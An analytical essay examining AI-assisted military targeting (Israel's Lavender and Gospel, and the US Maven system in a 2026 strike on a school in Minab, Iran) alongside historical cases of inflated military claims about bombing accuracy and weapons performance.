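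In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak argue that Lavender violates the law of war by design. They say the system scores everyone, and people who score above a chosen threshold become targets. Any threshold will mark some civilians, but so will any standard that human analysts apply. Their argument is therefore strongest if the officers were right that nobody properly checked the people above the threshold.

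### Rules of engagement or software?

The first investigation of the Gospel, by +972 Magazine, named three causes of the destruction: the use of AI, the army's wider permission to bomb non-military targets, and its looser limits on civilian deaths. Dorsey cites two investigations from December 2024 that differ in emphasis. The New York Times attributed many more civilian deaths to looser rules for bombing Hamas fighters, while the Washington Post focused on an "AI factory" that Israel had built for war.

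Considerable evidence suggests that command policy was important. On 9 October 2023, the army's spokesman said that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". In the first five days, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets were power targets, and a former intelligence official said that a link to Hamas could be found in any building in Gaza. Finding such links does not require machine learning. Another source said that officers sometimes struck based on a rough phone location, killing civilians, because getting a more precise one would have taken a little more work.

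Looser rules and faster software also multiply each other's effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army carries out 100 strikes on homes, each killing one civilian on average. If software raises the number of strikes to 1,000, 900 more civilians die. If commanders instead accept an average of five deaths per strike, 400 more die. If both happen, 5,000 die, which is 4,900 more than before. The two separate increases account for 1,300 of those additional deaths. The other 3,600 occur only because the changes came together, so nobody can sensibly attribute them to the rules or the software alone.

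The rules nevertheless had more influence than the software over what could be attacked. If commanders had refused to accept any civilian deaths in strikes on junior militants, they could not have used most of Lavender's list for night attacks on family homes, regardless of its length. With the looser rules but without the software, they could still have attacked the power targets and the homes that analysts already had on file.

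### Can lawful strikes erode restraint?

A large supply of targets may increase destruction even if the software is perfectly accurate. Shereshevsky, who worked on *Black Box Warfare*, argues this in an article with the Israeli law professor Yuval Shany. The law of war never obliges an army to attack a lawful target, and armies often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they cannot find and strike every lawful target.

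Software weakens the limit set by how quickly analysts can find targets. Shereshevsky compares analysts who find 100 lawful targets in a year with a system that generates 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. An army with such a system can come much closer to the maximum destruction that the law allows. The proportionality rule offers little protection against this, because lawyers apply it to one attack at a time. If a commander reasonably accepts two civilian deaths per strike, 100 strikes would kill 200 civilians and 10,000 would kill 20,000, and every strike may still pass the test.

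As one remedy, Shereshevsky and Shany consider presuming a strike unlawful if software helped to choose the target and the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number. Another option is to allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value" is hard to define and that an enemy might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians. A numerical limit could also lead officers to replace judgement with arithmetic, a risk Dorsey sees in existing casualty cut-offs. For example, they might treat a maximum of ten deaths as permission to cause nine.

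Shereshevsky calls the argument theoretical. It holds only if a shortage of targets had limited the bombing, the software ended that shortage, and commanders attacked the additional targets instead of choosing more carefully among them.

About 48 hours into the war, Chief of Staff Herzi Halevi reportedly told the Israeli cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Ben Daniel (2026) recounts this exchange from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, and argues that AI closed the gap between the number of targets the government wanted and the number the army's procedures could supply. He is a committed critic of the war, which he calls a genocide. He also writes that unintended deaths had increased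 earlier as Israeli bombs became more accurate, because precision became a reason to use more force.

But according to the same account, Netanyahu then said "I don't care about targets" and demanded that buildings be brought down. This supports the main objection to the restraint argument, that a state fighting this intensely would bomb widely without AI. Allied air forces destroyed much of Hamburg and Tokyo in the Second World War without any software, and Israel had planned attacks on civilian infrastructure to exert pressure since its 2006 war in Lebanon. Shereshevsky himself leaves open whether destruction would have been much lower without these systems.

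Wartime commanders in the 1940s, however, could treat whole districts as targets. An army whose lawyers require a file for every building needs a supply of files, so making targets easier to produce should make more difference to an army that follows legal procedure than to one that ignores it. It is unknown what Israel's army would have done if it had run out of files.

The published strike rates don't fully support either view. The air force hit 750 targets a day in the first two days, and the army averaged about 540 a day over the first five days and about 430 over the first 35. The 51-day war of 2014 averaged fewer than 150 a day. The rate rose sharply between the two wars but fell during the second, when the supply of targets was supposedly growing. Perhaps Israel first used up a stock of prepared targets and then relied on software to produce more. But the Gospel had been in use since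 at least 2021 and may have helped build that stock. The two wars also had very different aims.

Military records could settle much of this. Investigators could use logs of which targets came from software to count how many strikes depended on it. If aircraft stayed on the ground because no approved targets were left, the shortage of targets was real. If approved targets waited for aircraft and bombs, more targets could not have increased the destruction much. The reported use of unguided bombs to save expensive ones suggests that at least precision weapons were also scarce. Investigators could also compare strikes just before and after the army approved Lavender, provided the limits on civilian deaths stayed the same, or look at days when the software failed.

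An experiment could test the psychological part of the argument without access to secret records. Researchers could give officers the same objective, weapons and legal advice, but give some a list of 20 lawful targets and others a list of 200. If officers with the longer list ordered many more strikes than the objective required, this would be direct evidence that a large supply of targets weakens restraint. The experiment would not show how the same officers would behave if a prime minister were demanding 5,000 targets.

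## How did a US missile strike hit a school in Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of its war with Iran, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One was apparently the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, where missiles killed more than 150 people, most of them children. As in Belgrade in 1999, accurate weapons seem to have hit the wrong building because of an outdated record. But this time the staff who prepared the targets were also using the Maven Smart System, and how much that contributed is disputed.

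By mid-October 2026 the United States had not formally accepted responsibility or released its investigation. Much is known about the school and the attack from satellite images, missile fragments and witnesses. But most of the public information about the American planning comes from officials speaking anonymously to journalists, and some of it is available only in one news outlet's summary of another's report.

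### From naval base to school

The school building used to be part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that a wall had separated the building from the rest of the compound since some time between 2013 and 2016, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The naval installation was still less than 100 yards away.

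Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian casualties, quotes a Reuters investigation that found other evidence that the building was a school. Satellite images showed brightly coloured walls as early as 2018 and playground markings in the months before the strike. The school also appeared in a local business listing and had a website with dozens of photographs of its pupils.

Anyone who already suspects that the building is a school can easily find this evidence. But an analyst who believes it is a naval facility has no reason to look for a school website, and a new wall inside a military compound could have many purposes.

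At least one American analyst noticed the changes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation, says the analyst flagged them in 2019 in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, and the information never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

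The note's exact contents are unclear. According to The Decoder's headline, it said that the site was a school, but the article mentions only "changes". *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, a New Indian Express summary of a Bloomberg investigation, also says that the analyst identified some changes. A note that mentioned only a wall would have given a reviewer a reason to look again, but one that identified a school should have been enough to take the building off the list.

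The gap between the two systems was part of a wider problem. The target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data was 10 or 20 years old.

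The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the Minab target was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall had stood for at least three years and the coloured walls were already visible from space. The age of the imagery therefore can't fully explain the mistake, because someone who examined it carefully could have seen what the analyst saw in 2019.

Commanders may also have received a more direct warning. CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in a database that intelligence on Iranian targets was outdated, according to Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026). Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the story, so its summary may be unreliable. If the summary is accurate, the failure was more serious than a lost note, because the people who approved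 the target had reason to doubt their files and went ahead without rechecking them.

### Approving a thousand targets in days

Officials told Bloomberg that negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, leaving staff only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. This work would normally have taken much longer. For comparison, NATO attacked about 900 targets in its 78-day air campaign of 1999.

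Former military officials interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said the compound was probably a deliberate target on a list that US Central Command had built up over decades. They said reviewers would normally recheck such a target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If the reviewers noticed something odd, they could ask for software to compare old and new satellite images in detail. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab.

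Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the proposed target. The officials who described the investigation to Bloomberg said confidence that it was a military site stayed high throughout. Nobody from Central Command's civilian-protection team, which the Pentagon had cut heavily, reviewed the site. If the reviewers all started from the same database entry, their agreement was weak evidence that the entry was right.

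It is unknown whether Central Command also requested the optional vetting by the intelligence agencies. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. But vetting is meant for riskier targets, and the outdated record, which listed the building as a naval facility in an IRGC compound, may have made the target seem too low-risk to qualify.

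### The missiles

American and Israeli strikes on Iran began at 9:45 a.m. local time, according to US officials cited by Amnesty International (2026). The provincial governor said that missiles struck the school an hour later, but most of the witnesses Airwars quotes remember a later time. An injured teacher put the first explosion at about 11:16. One mother said that the school called her at 11:08 and that her husband arrived at 11:20, just as a missile struck. The first social media reports, shortly after 11:30, also fit the later time.

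By then the staff were sending the children home. One teacher, Nasim Neyestani, had started phoning parents herself after hearing of strikes on Tehran, and 14 of her 22 pupils left in time. She was told to take the other eight to the prayer room, which seemed safer. A missile hit it, killing her and all eight children.

A spokesman for Iran's education ministry said there were three attacks on the school, but Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* reports that the Pentagon's internal investigation found that two Tomahawk cruise missiles had hit it. In some Iranian accounts, the attackers aimed the second missile at survivors of the first. The injured teacher said that less than a minute separated the two, and another teacher remembered two sounds at once. Two missiles sent to the same planned target could also arrive that close together, so the timing does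 not show that the second was aimed at survivors.

The missile fragments are the best evidence of who fired. Munitions experts identified them from photographs as parts of a Tomahawk, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have that missile. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded in early March that the attackers had used highly accurate guided weapons and that these had not strayed off course. The attackers therefore probably hit the building they aimed at but had misidentified it.

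Reuters found that the attack also hit at least six other buildings, all in the adjacent military compound. This is consistent with planners having chosen targets from an old map of the base that showed the school as another military building.

The number of deaths is also uncertain. In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave a figure of at least 175, while Iranian state media reported 168. In April, the Minab prosecutor reduced the official total to 156. The dead were 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door and a six-month-old fetus. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman had said that about 40 per cent of the bodies could not be identified at first, so early counts may have included some victims twice.

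Airwars, which looks for independent evidence for each victim's name, counts between 157 and 168 people killed, including at least 123 children.

### Who blamed AI, and on what evidence?

People suspected AI within days, because the military was known to be using Maven and Claude, and Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified the result. Senate Democrats had sent a similar letter.

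Early arguments for blaming AI relied largely on the scale of the attack. Military Times cites a Washington Post report that Maven generated hundreds of sets of coordinates in the first 24 hours. The Decoder later wrote that Claude had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, though that may be the number struck rather than the number suggested. Neither figure shows how the school got onto the target list. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates for this strike from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

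Albergotti's sources blamed people, pointing to the thousands of analysts who build target lists before a war. They said that AI is mostly designed to help find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at satellite imagery or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

The sources' description of normal procedure is plausible, and it suggests that a model is unlikely to have picked out the school by itself. But the sources were former officials and people familiar with only "aspects of" the campaign, and they spoke less than three weeks after the strike. Albergotti's claim about AI depends on what the AI is asked to do. A program that compares images would flag the school's new wall, but it would also flag new sheds and car parks at bases all over Iran, so a person would still have to work out which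 changes mattered.

In September, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's investigators had a more complicated view. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a later Bloomberg article carried by The Straits Times, reports that they found flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI had all contributed. The New Indian Express adds that some military personnel expected Maven to detect inconsistent or outdated intelligence behind potential targets.

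Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since developed a Maven tool for re-examining the intelligence behind a target.

Palantir and the investigators could both be right. If Maven was not designed to check the age of a record, it may have worked as intended while its users mistakenly relied on it to do so. The published accounts do not show whether that mistake came from Palantir's presentations, military training or the users' own assumptions.

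The accounts also leave out how many people expected Maven to catch old intelligence, and whether any of them reviewed the school. To show that the expectation contributed to these deaths, investigators would need evidence that someone skipped or shortened a check because of it. They may have such evidence, but only a summary of their conclusion is public.

### When no alarm seems reassuring

Bloomberg's account of Minab describes the less studied form of automation bias, in which people trust a machine because it gave no warning. Most experiments on military decisions test only whether people follow a machine's wrong advice.

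The caution that West Point cadets and Israeli personnel showed about an AI's advice may not help when the AI flags nothing. An officer who is suspicious of a machine's recommendations may still assume that it would have flagged an outdated file. He has no recommendation or explanation to question, and he may not even feel that he is relying on the machine.

How much the lack of a warning should reassure him depends on what the software checks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 target records are stale, and that the software flags 18 of them and no good ones. Two stale records remain among the 982 without a warning, so the risk that any one of these is stale is about 0.2 per cent. If the software does not check for stale records, the risk is 2 per cent. The officer sees no warning in either case, so if he wrongly believes that the software is checking, he will underestimate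 the risk by a factor of ten.

People also make wrong assumptions about what their colleagues have checked, as the military reviewers did when they trusted the CIA's coordinates in Belgrade. An officer can ask a colleague what he checked. He could also find out what Maven checks, but first he has to suspect that it might not be what he thinks.

CNN's report of bypassed warnings is hard to reconcile with this explanation. If commanders saw warnings that their intelligence was old, they did not lack an alarm. Perhaps the warnings were in the database but did not appear in Maven, so only some people saw them. Or perhaps so many Iranian records carried warnings that commanders began to ignore the warnings. A better alarm might have helped if the staff received no warning, but it would have helped much less if commanders were already overriding the warnings they had.

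### Which failures needed AI?

Most of the reported failures could have happened before Maven existed.

| Reported failure | Public evidence | Did it need AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The database still listed the school as a military facility | Anonymous officials; satellite images confirm that the site had changed | No |
| The analyst's 2019 note did not reach the database | Anonymous officials | No |
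| Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | CNN, as relayed by Press TV | No |
| Several reviews accepted the old classification | Anonymous officials | No |
| Staff had only days to review over 1,000 targets | Anonymous officials | Possibly |
| Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence | Anonymous officials | It needed software that people believed could do this |

The pace is the hardest to judge. Central Command's target list predated Maven, and the collapse of negotiations set the timetable. But without the software, staff might not have been able to prepare 1,000 strikes in time. Commanders would then have had to attack fewer targets on the first day, delay the attack, or shorten the checks even further. The first two options would have made the school safer, but only if planners had left it off the shorter list or someone had used the extra time to look at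 the building again.

A delay of even a few hours might have saved most of the children, because parents were already collecting them. If software helped determine the order of the strikes, it could have affected the number of deaths even if it did not select the school as a target. No public account describes how the planners decided the order.

Only the failure in the last row of the table clearly depended on the new technology, and even that one may have had little to do with machine learning, since an ordinary query can find old records. Officers may have expected more of Maven because people called it AI, but that is a guess.

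AI could also have helped prevent the strike. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated system could compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag conflicts for a person to review. The business listing that Reuters found suggests that such a check could have worked for this school, though it would not protect a clinic or shelter with no online presence.

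On the public evidence, the outdated record was probably the main cause of the strike, and reliance on Maven may have removed a chance to catch the error. Claude's role is unknown, and no account of the investigation connects it to the selection of this building.

### The UN finding and the unreleased report

On 17 September, the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that US forces had struck the school and had thereby committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That standard of proof is lower than the one for a criminal conviction, and the report is not legally binding. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the experts considered the school building the intended point of impact, and ruled out a stray missile or collateral damage from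 an attack on the nearby compound.

The mission attributed the mistake to US reliance on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The anonymous accounts of the Pentagon's investigation emphasise the old database entry instead. Both explanations may be true, since an officer who believes that a building belongs to the IRGC will more readily believe that a commander is inside. But a report about a person's whereabouts is new intelligence, and somebody should have checked it separately from the building's classification.

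The experts also concluded that the United States was reckless, not just negligent, because it struck the building while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object." The reported database warnings matter here because a commander who saw a warning about old intelligence and went ahead is easier to call reckless than one who trusted a file that several specialists had approved. The target folder and its review dates could help show which of these happened, but the United States has not published them.

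The White House accused the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades" and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. In the statements Gulf News quoted, neither disputed a specific fact about the school.

American officials have admitted very little on the record. President Donald Trump first blamed Iran, then said he did not know enough about the strike. In June he said "nobody" had purposefully attacked the school. That statement does not contradict the UN mission's finding of recklessness, which does not require intent to hit a school.

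Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, came closest to an admission when he told a House committee on 19 May that the incident "correlated with a US strike", but he did not accept responsibility. He also said the school was on an active IRGC base. The UN experts found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes, and being close to a base does not by itself make a school a military objective.

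An anonymous US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. Cooper said he ordered a comprehensive investigation, led by an outside organisation, as soon as he learned of the preliminary inquiry, and that it was nearing its end by May. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, CNN reported in July that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike. Stewart and Ali's (2026) *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* reported on 13 July that members of Congress were calling on the Pentagon to release the findings.

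By mid-October the Pentagon had still not released the report. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months, and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said officially that the investigation was continuing. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon treated the investigation as unfinished.

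## How does enthusiasm for a technology distort judgements of it?

Some of the staff who prepared the strike on the Minab school reportedly expected Maven to notice outdated intelligence, which Palantir says is not its responsibility. Such expectations come partly from what officials and manufacturers say about a system, and often nobody checks those claims for years. In several older cases, someone eventually compared the claim with other evidence and usually found a large difference.

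### Bomber crews and their photographs

At the start of the Second World War, Britain's Bomber Command knew little about its night raids beyond what the crews reported when they landed. A crew that had flown for hours over a blacked-out country could honestly claim to have bombed a place it had never reached. By 1941 the air force was fitting its bombers with cameras that took a picture when the bombs fell. David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant, compared 633 of these photographs with the crews' claims and reported his findings that August.

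Only one in three of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target had come within five miles of it. Over the Ruhr, a hazy industrial region of Germany, the figure was one in ten. It was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen under a new moon. Five miles is a generous standard, since a circle of that radius covers about 79 square miles. The figures also left out crews who admitted they had not attacked.

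As a second check, ibiblio's *Toward the Offensive*, a chapter of the official history of the Royal Air Force, compares German records for Cologne with the crews' reports for June 1941 to February 1942. Crews reported dropping about 6,600 high-explosive bombs and 147,000 incendiaries on the city. The Germans recorded 1,100 high-explosive bombs, about one in six of those reported, and 12,000 incendiaries, about one in twelve. They may have missed some of the small incendiaries, but they are unlikely to have missed five-sixths of the high-explosive bombs. Cologne was easier to find than the towns of the Ruhr.

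Senior commanders called Butt's statistics faulty and commissioned another study, which calculated that 4,000 bombers could destroy 43 German towns. According to ibiblio, the Air Staff did accept the photographs and began building a better force, under "a complacent publicity which kept everyone happy". In the same period, the British chiefs of staff told the Americans that evidence of the bombing's effect on German life was increasing.

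Some hopes for new equipment were also premature. Much of the bomber force was to have Gee, a radio navigation aid, by March 1942, and the air force expected it to revolutionise night bombing. According to a Canadian official history, the raids on German cities that April were "every bit as bad as before", and photographs rarely showed the target. Accuracy improved later in the war, with further navigation aids, radar and specialist crews who marked the targets.

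Airmen sometimes claimed fewer aircraft than they shot down. According to ibiblio's figures, British fighter pilots operating over northern France up to June 1941 claimed 44 German aircraft but shot down 58.

### Trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

In 1966 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, was disappointed with the bombing of North Vietnam and wanted another way to stop supplies from reaching the South. A group of university scientists proposed a barrier of mines and electronic sensors. McNamara put a general in charge of building it before the Joint Chiefs of Staff had given their opinion of the scientists' study. The part that survived, Igloo White, used sensors to detect trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of jungle roads through Laos.

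According to *Igloo White* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2004), aircraft dropped about 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail to detect sounds or ground vibrations. Other aircraft relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where two of the most powerful computers then available matched them to a map of the trail. Analysts worked out where a convoy was heading, and attack aircraft could arrive within five minutes. Frogs, thunder and wind set off false alarms, and the North Vietnamese caused more by driving animals along the trail. An Air Force officer said in 1971 that the enemy, who used to have darkness and trees to hide in, now "has nothing."

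The Air Force reported 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the 1968–69 dry season, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in the one after that. Staff of a Senate subcommittee wrote that most officials cut such figures by about 30 per cent, which would reduce the 20,000 to 14,000. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75 per cent, leaving 5,000.

The Senate staff also pointed out that the year's total exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam. That comparison is not decisive, because it sets a year's losses against the trucks present at one time. A country that started with 8,000 trucks and imported 15,000 during the year could lose 20,000 and still have 3,000. The Air Force historian Eduard Mark later found that North Vietnam's truck imports roughly matched the claimed losses. He did not regard this as proof, and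 imports might also have risen because the army needed more trucks. The 75 per cent discount was arbitrary too. Air & Space Forces Magazine concludes that operations staff tended to claim too much and intelligence staff to accept too little.

The crews' own reports continued to impress the Air Force. Project CHECO was the service's programme for recording its operations in South-East Asia. One of its wartime studies credits crews of the B-57G, a bomber adapted for night attack, with destroying or damaging more than 1,900 trucks. Fewer than 100 of these were listed as "damaged", which the study calls "even more impressive". The low number could mean that the weapons usually destroyed whatever they hit, or that crews who saw a fire in the dark recorded a destroyed truck without being able to check. The study also reports a sharp increase in secondary fires and explosions, which is some evidence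 of real damage.

The campaign's purpose was to stop supplies, and destroyed trucks were only a proxy for that. Thousands of trucks could burn without much effect on the war if enough others got through. The CIA's *Logistics Impact of Interdiction Operations in South Laos* (1970) records that Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, asked the agency for its best estimate of the supplies stopped. Nalty's *The War against Trucks* (2005), an official Air Force history, concludes that the campaign only inconvenienced the enemy. In 1972 North Vietnamese tanks came all the way down the trail undetected.

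### Patriot and the precision bombs of 1991

During the Gulf War, Patriot batteries defended Israel and Saudi Arabia against Iraq's Scud missiles, and television viewers saw bright explosions in the night sky. On 15 February 1991, President George H. W. Bush told factory workers at Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, that the system had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it engaged. The Army later reduced its estimate of Patriot's success rate to over 70 per cent in Saudi Arabia and over 40 per cent in Israel. An Army general explained to Congress that "intercepted" had meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths.

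The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, reviewed the evidence on Patriot in September 1992 and found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 per cent of engagements. For most of the rest, nobody had collected data that could show whether Patriot had succeeded or failed. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied television footage and argued that the true success rate might be close to zero. The Army and Raytheon replied that ordinary cameras were too slow to record an interception. The American crews who went to Iraq in 2003 therefore trusted Patriot partly because of an earlier success that nobody had established.

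In 1997 the same agency examined the air campaign. The Air Force had reported that 80 per cent of the bombs dropped by its F-117 stealth aircraft hit their targets, but the auditors put the rate between 41 and 60 per cent. About a third of the reported hits lacked supporting evidence or conflicted with other data. A manufacturer had promised "one bomb for one target" in advertising its laser-guided bombs, but the auditors found that an average of four were used on each target they could check.

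Even so, people who had expected a lot from guided bombs were largely right. Between 1965 and 1968, American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam without bringing it down. In May 1972, a small force with laser-guided bombs brought it down in one raid. An Air Force history on the government site GovInfo lists these bombs among the developments that the war forced and that later brought radical change.

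Greater accuracy brings such a large gain because the number of bombs needed falls with the square of the miss distance. Suppose a bomb has to land within 10 metres of a target to destroy it, and misses scatter evenly around the aiming point in a bell-shaped pattern. If half of all bombs land within 100 metres, the chance that one lands within 10 is 1 − 2^(−0.01), or about 0.7 per cent, so an even chance of success takes 100 bombs. If half land within 10 metres, one bomb gives the same chance. A force that claims 80 per cent of its bombs hit when only 50 per cent do has exaggerated, but it is still far more effective than one that needs 100 bombs for an even chance. Accuracy doesn't help if planners have chosen the wrong building, as they did in Belgrade.

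### "Not a single collateral death"

In June 2011 John Brennan, President Barack Obama's chief counterterrorism adviser, said that for nearly a year American counterterrorism operations had not caused "a single collateral death". He was widely understood to mean the CIA's drone strikes in Pakistan, which the government did not officially acknowledge. That July the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit, reported that at least 45 civilians appeared to have died in ten strikes during that period. One missile attack, in March 2011, hit a meeting of tribal elders and killed about 40 people. American officials maintained that the dead were militants, but Pakistan's army said they were civilians.

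Brennan then changed the claim, telling the New York Times that the government had "not found credible evidence" of such deaths. Unlike the original, the new claim depended on how hard the government had looked. In 2012 the newspaper reported that officials counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. The government denied using such a rule when it published its own totals in 2016. It estimated that 473 strikes outside the main war zones from 2009 to 2015 had killed between 64 and 116 civilians, but it did not break the figures down by year, so they do not show what happened in the year Brennan described.

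| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| British night crews attacked their targets (1941) | Bombing photographs | One in three came within five miles |
| 20,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in Laos (1970–71) | Intelligence agencies' discount | About 5,000, by a formula that was itself a guess |
| Patriot intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds (1991) | Congressional auditors | Strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in 9% of engagements |
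| 80% of F-117 bombs hit (1991) | Congressional auditors | 41–60% |
| No civilian deaths in nearly a year (2011) | Journalists' investigation | At least 45 deaths in ten strikes |

In each of these cases, somebody doubted the claim enough to check it, so the cases can't show how often military claims are inflated in general. They also involve different kinds of error. The British crews believed what they reported, while Bush presented his figure using a word that most listeners would have understood differently from the Army.

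### Why people want to believe a claim

Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, found a pattern in her own games that resembles McNamara's decision. In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, she describes players who faced a hopeless position on the brink of nuclear war and then received a computer exploit that could attack the enemy's nuclear command system. They were told that nobody knew how far its effects would reach or how long they would last, but they "wished away the uncertainty" because the exploit offered a way out. Those who knew least about nuclear strategy were the most likely to use it.

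The finding suggests that people can believe most strongly in a new technology when their alternatives are worst, which is also when an error does the most harm. Real leaders might be more careful than players in a game, who face no real consequences. Schneider adds that many AI products are designed to inspire confidence, so users may not see how uncertain the answers are.

### Counting what is easy to count

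An air force can count trucks, bombs and sorties the same evening, but it may need months to learn whether the enemy ran short of supplies, and it may have to send someone to the site to find out who died in a house. Officials under pressure to report progress therefore tend to report activity rather than results. People sometimes call this the McNamara fallacy, after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary who relied on statistics in Vietnam.

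Many published claims about AI targeting are also counts of activity. Cameron Stanley's figure of 13,000 targets struck in Iran, like the truck totals, does not show how many the new technology found. Other examples are Kochavi's 100 targets a day and Maven's 100,000 users. These counts may well be accurate, and they matter to a commander who needs speed, but they do not show how many of the targets were correct.

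Counting targets can also reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a commander judges two cells by how many targets they nominate in a week. One nominates 300, of which 30 are wrong. The other spends more time on each file and nominates 200, of which 4 are wrong. The first cell produces more correct targets, 270 against 196, but also more than seven times as many mistakes. If nobody counts the mistakes, the commander sees only that the second cell is slower.

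### The cell of 20 and the staff of 2,000

The best-known claim about Maven's efficiency comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, was about as efficient as the cell of some 2,000 people used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

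The comparison measures how much targeting work each group does for its size, and gives no rate of wrong targets for either. If both groups processed 1,000 targets, and the larger group made 20 errors and the smaller one 40, the claim of a hundredfold saving in staff would still be true. Probasco wrote the study from outside the military, but the evidence for the smaller cell came largely from the corps itself, which had spent years developing the software with its contractors in a series of exercises.

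An exercise would be a good place to measure accuracy, because the organisers know what is at each location. But the work may be easier in an exercise than it was in 2003, when staff were running a war against an enemy trying to mislead them. The two groups may also have done different tasks. If the 2,000 included people who planned flights or assessed damage, and the 20 did not, part of the saving comes from counting different jobs.

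Drew Cukor's estimate that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data can be used to roughly test the claimed reduction from 2,000 people to 20. If software did all the collecting instantly and changed nothing else, the remaining 3 per cent of the work would still need 60 people. To get down to 20, the cell would also have to do the analysis in a third of the time, or do less of it. Both figures are rough, so this does not disprove the claim, but it is a reason to ask what happened to the time people used to spend thinking about each target.

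Much of the saving is probably real. People can do far more when they don't have to carry printouts between terminals. A commander could use the time saved to check targets more thoroughly, but the comparison doesn't show whether anyone did.

### Assessors inside the programme

Crews assessed their own bombing in 1941, the Army assessed its own Patriot missiles, and the Air Force counted the trucks it claimed to have destroyed. They could all overstate their success without lying. When evidence is ambiguous, people who have worked on a system for years, and whose budget or promotion depends on it, have more reason to question signs of failure than signs of success.

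Crootof points out that military contractors rarely understate what their products can do, and that American law largely protects them from paying for the harm a defective product causes. She therefore gives great weight to Anthropic's public statement that its models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. An admission against a company's commercial interest is better evidence than an advertisement, but Anthropic also sells its products partly on a reputation for caution, so the statement isn't a substitute for test results.

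Assessors who rely on the sensors used to choose the target can also repeat the original mistake, as the Pentagon's reviewers could when they used the military's own video. If a model in Maven mistook a van for a missile launcher before a strike and then labelled the wreckage, the second label would add almost no evidence, yet it might be counted as a success. The British photographs were useful because the camera recorded the ground below the aircraft, wherever the crew thought they were.

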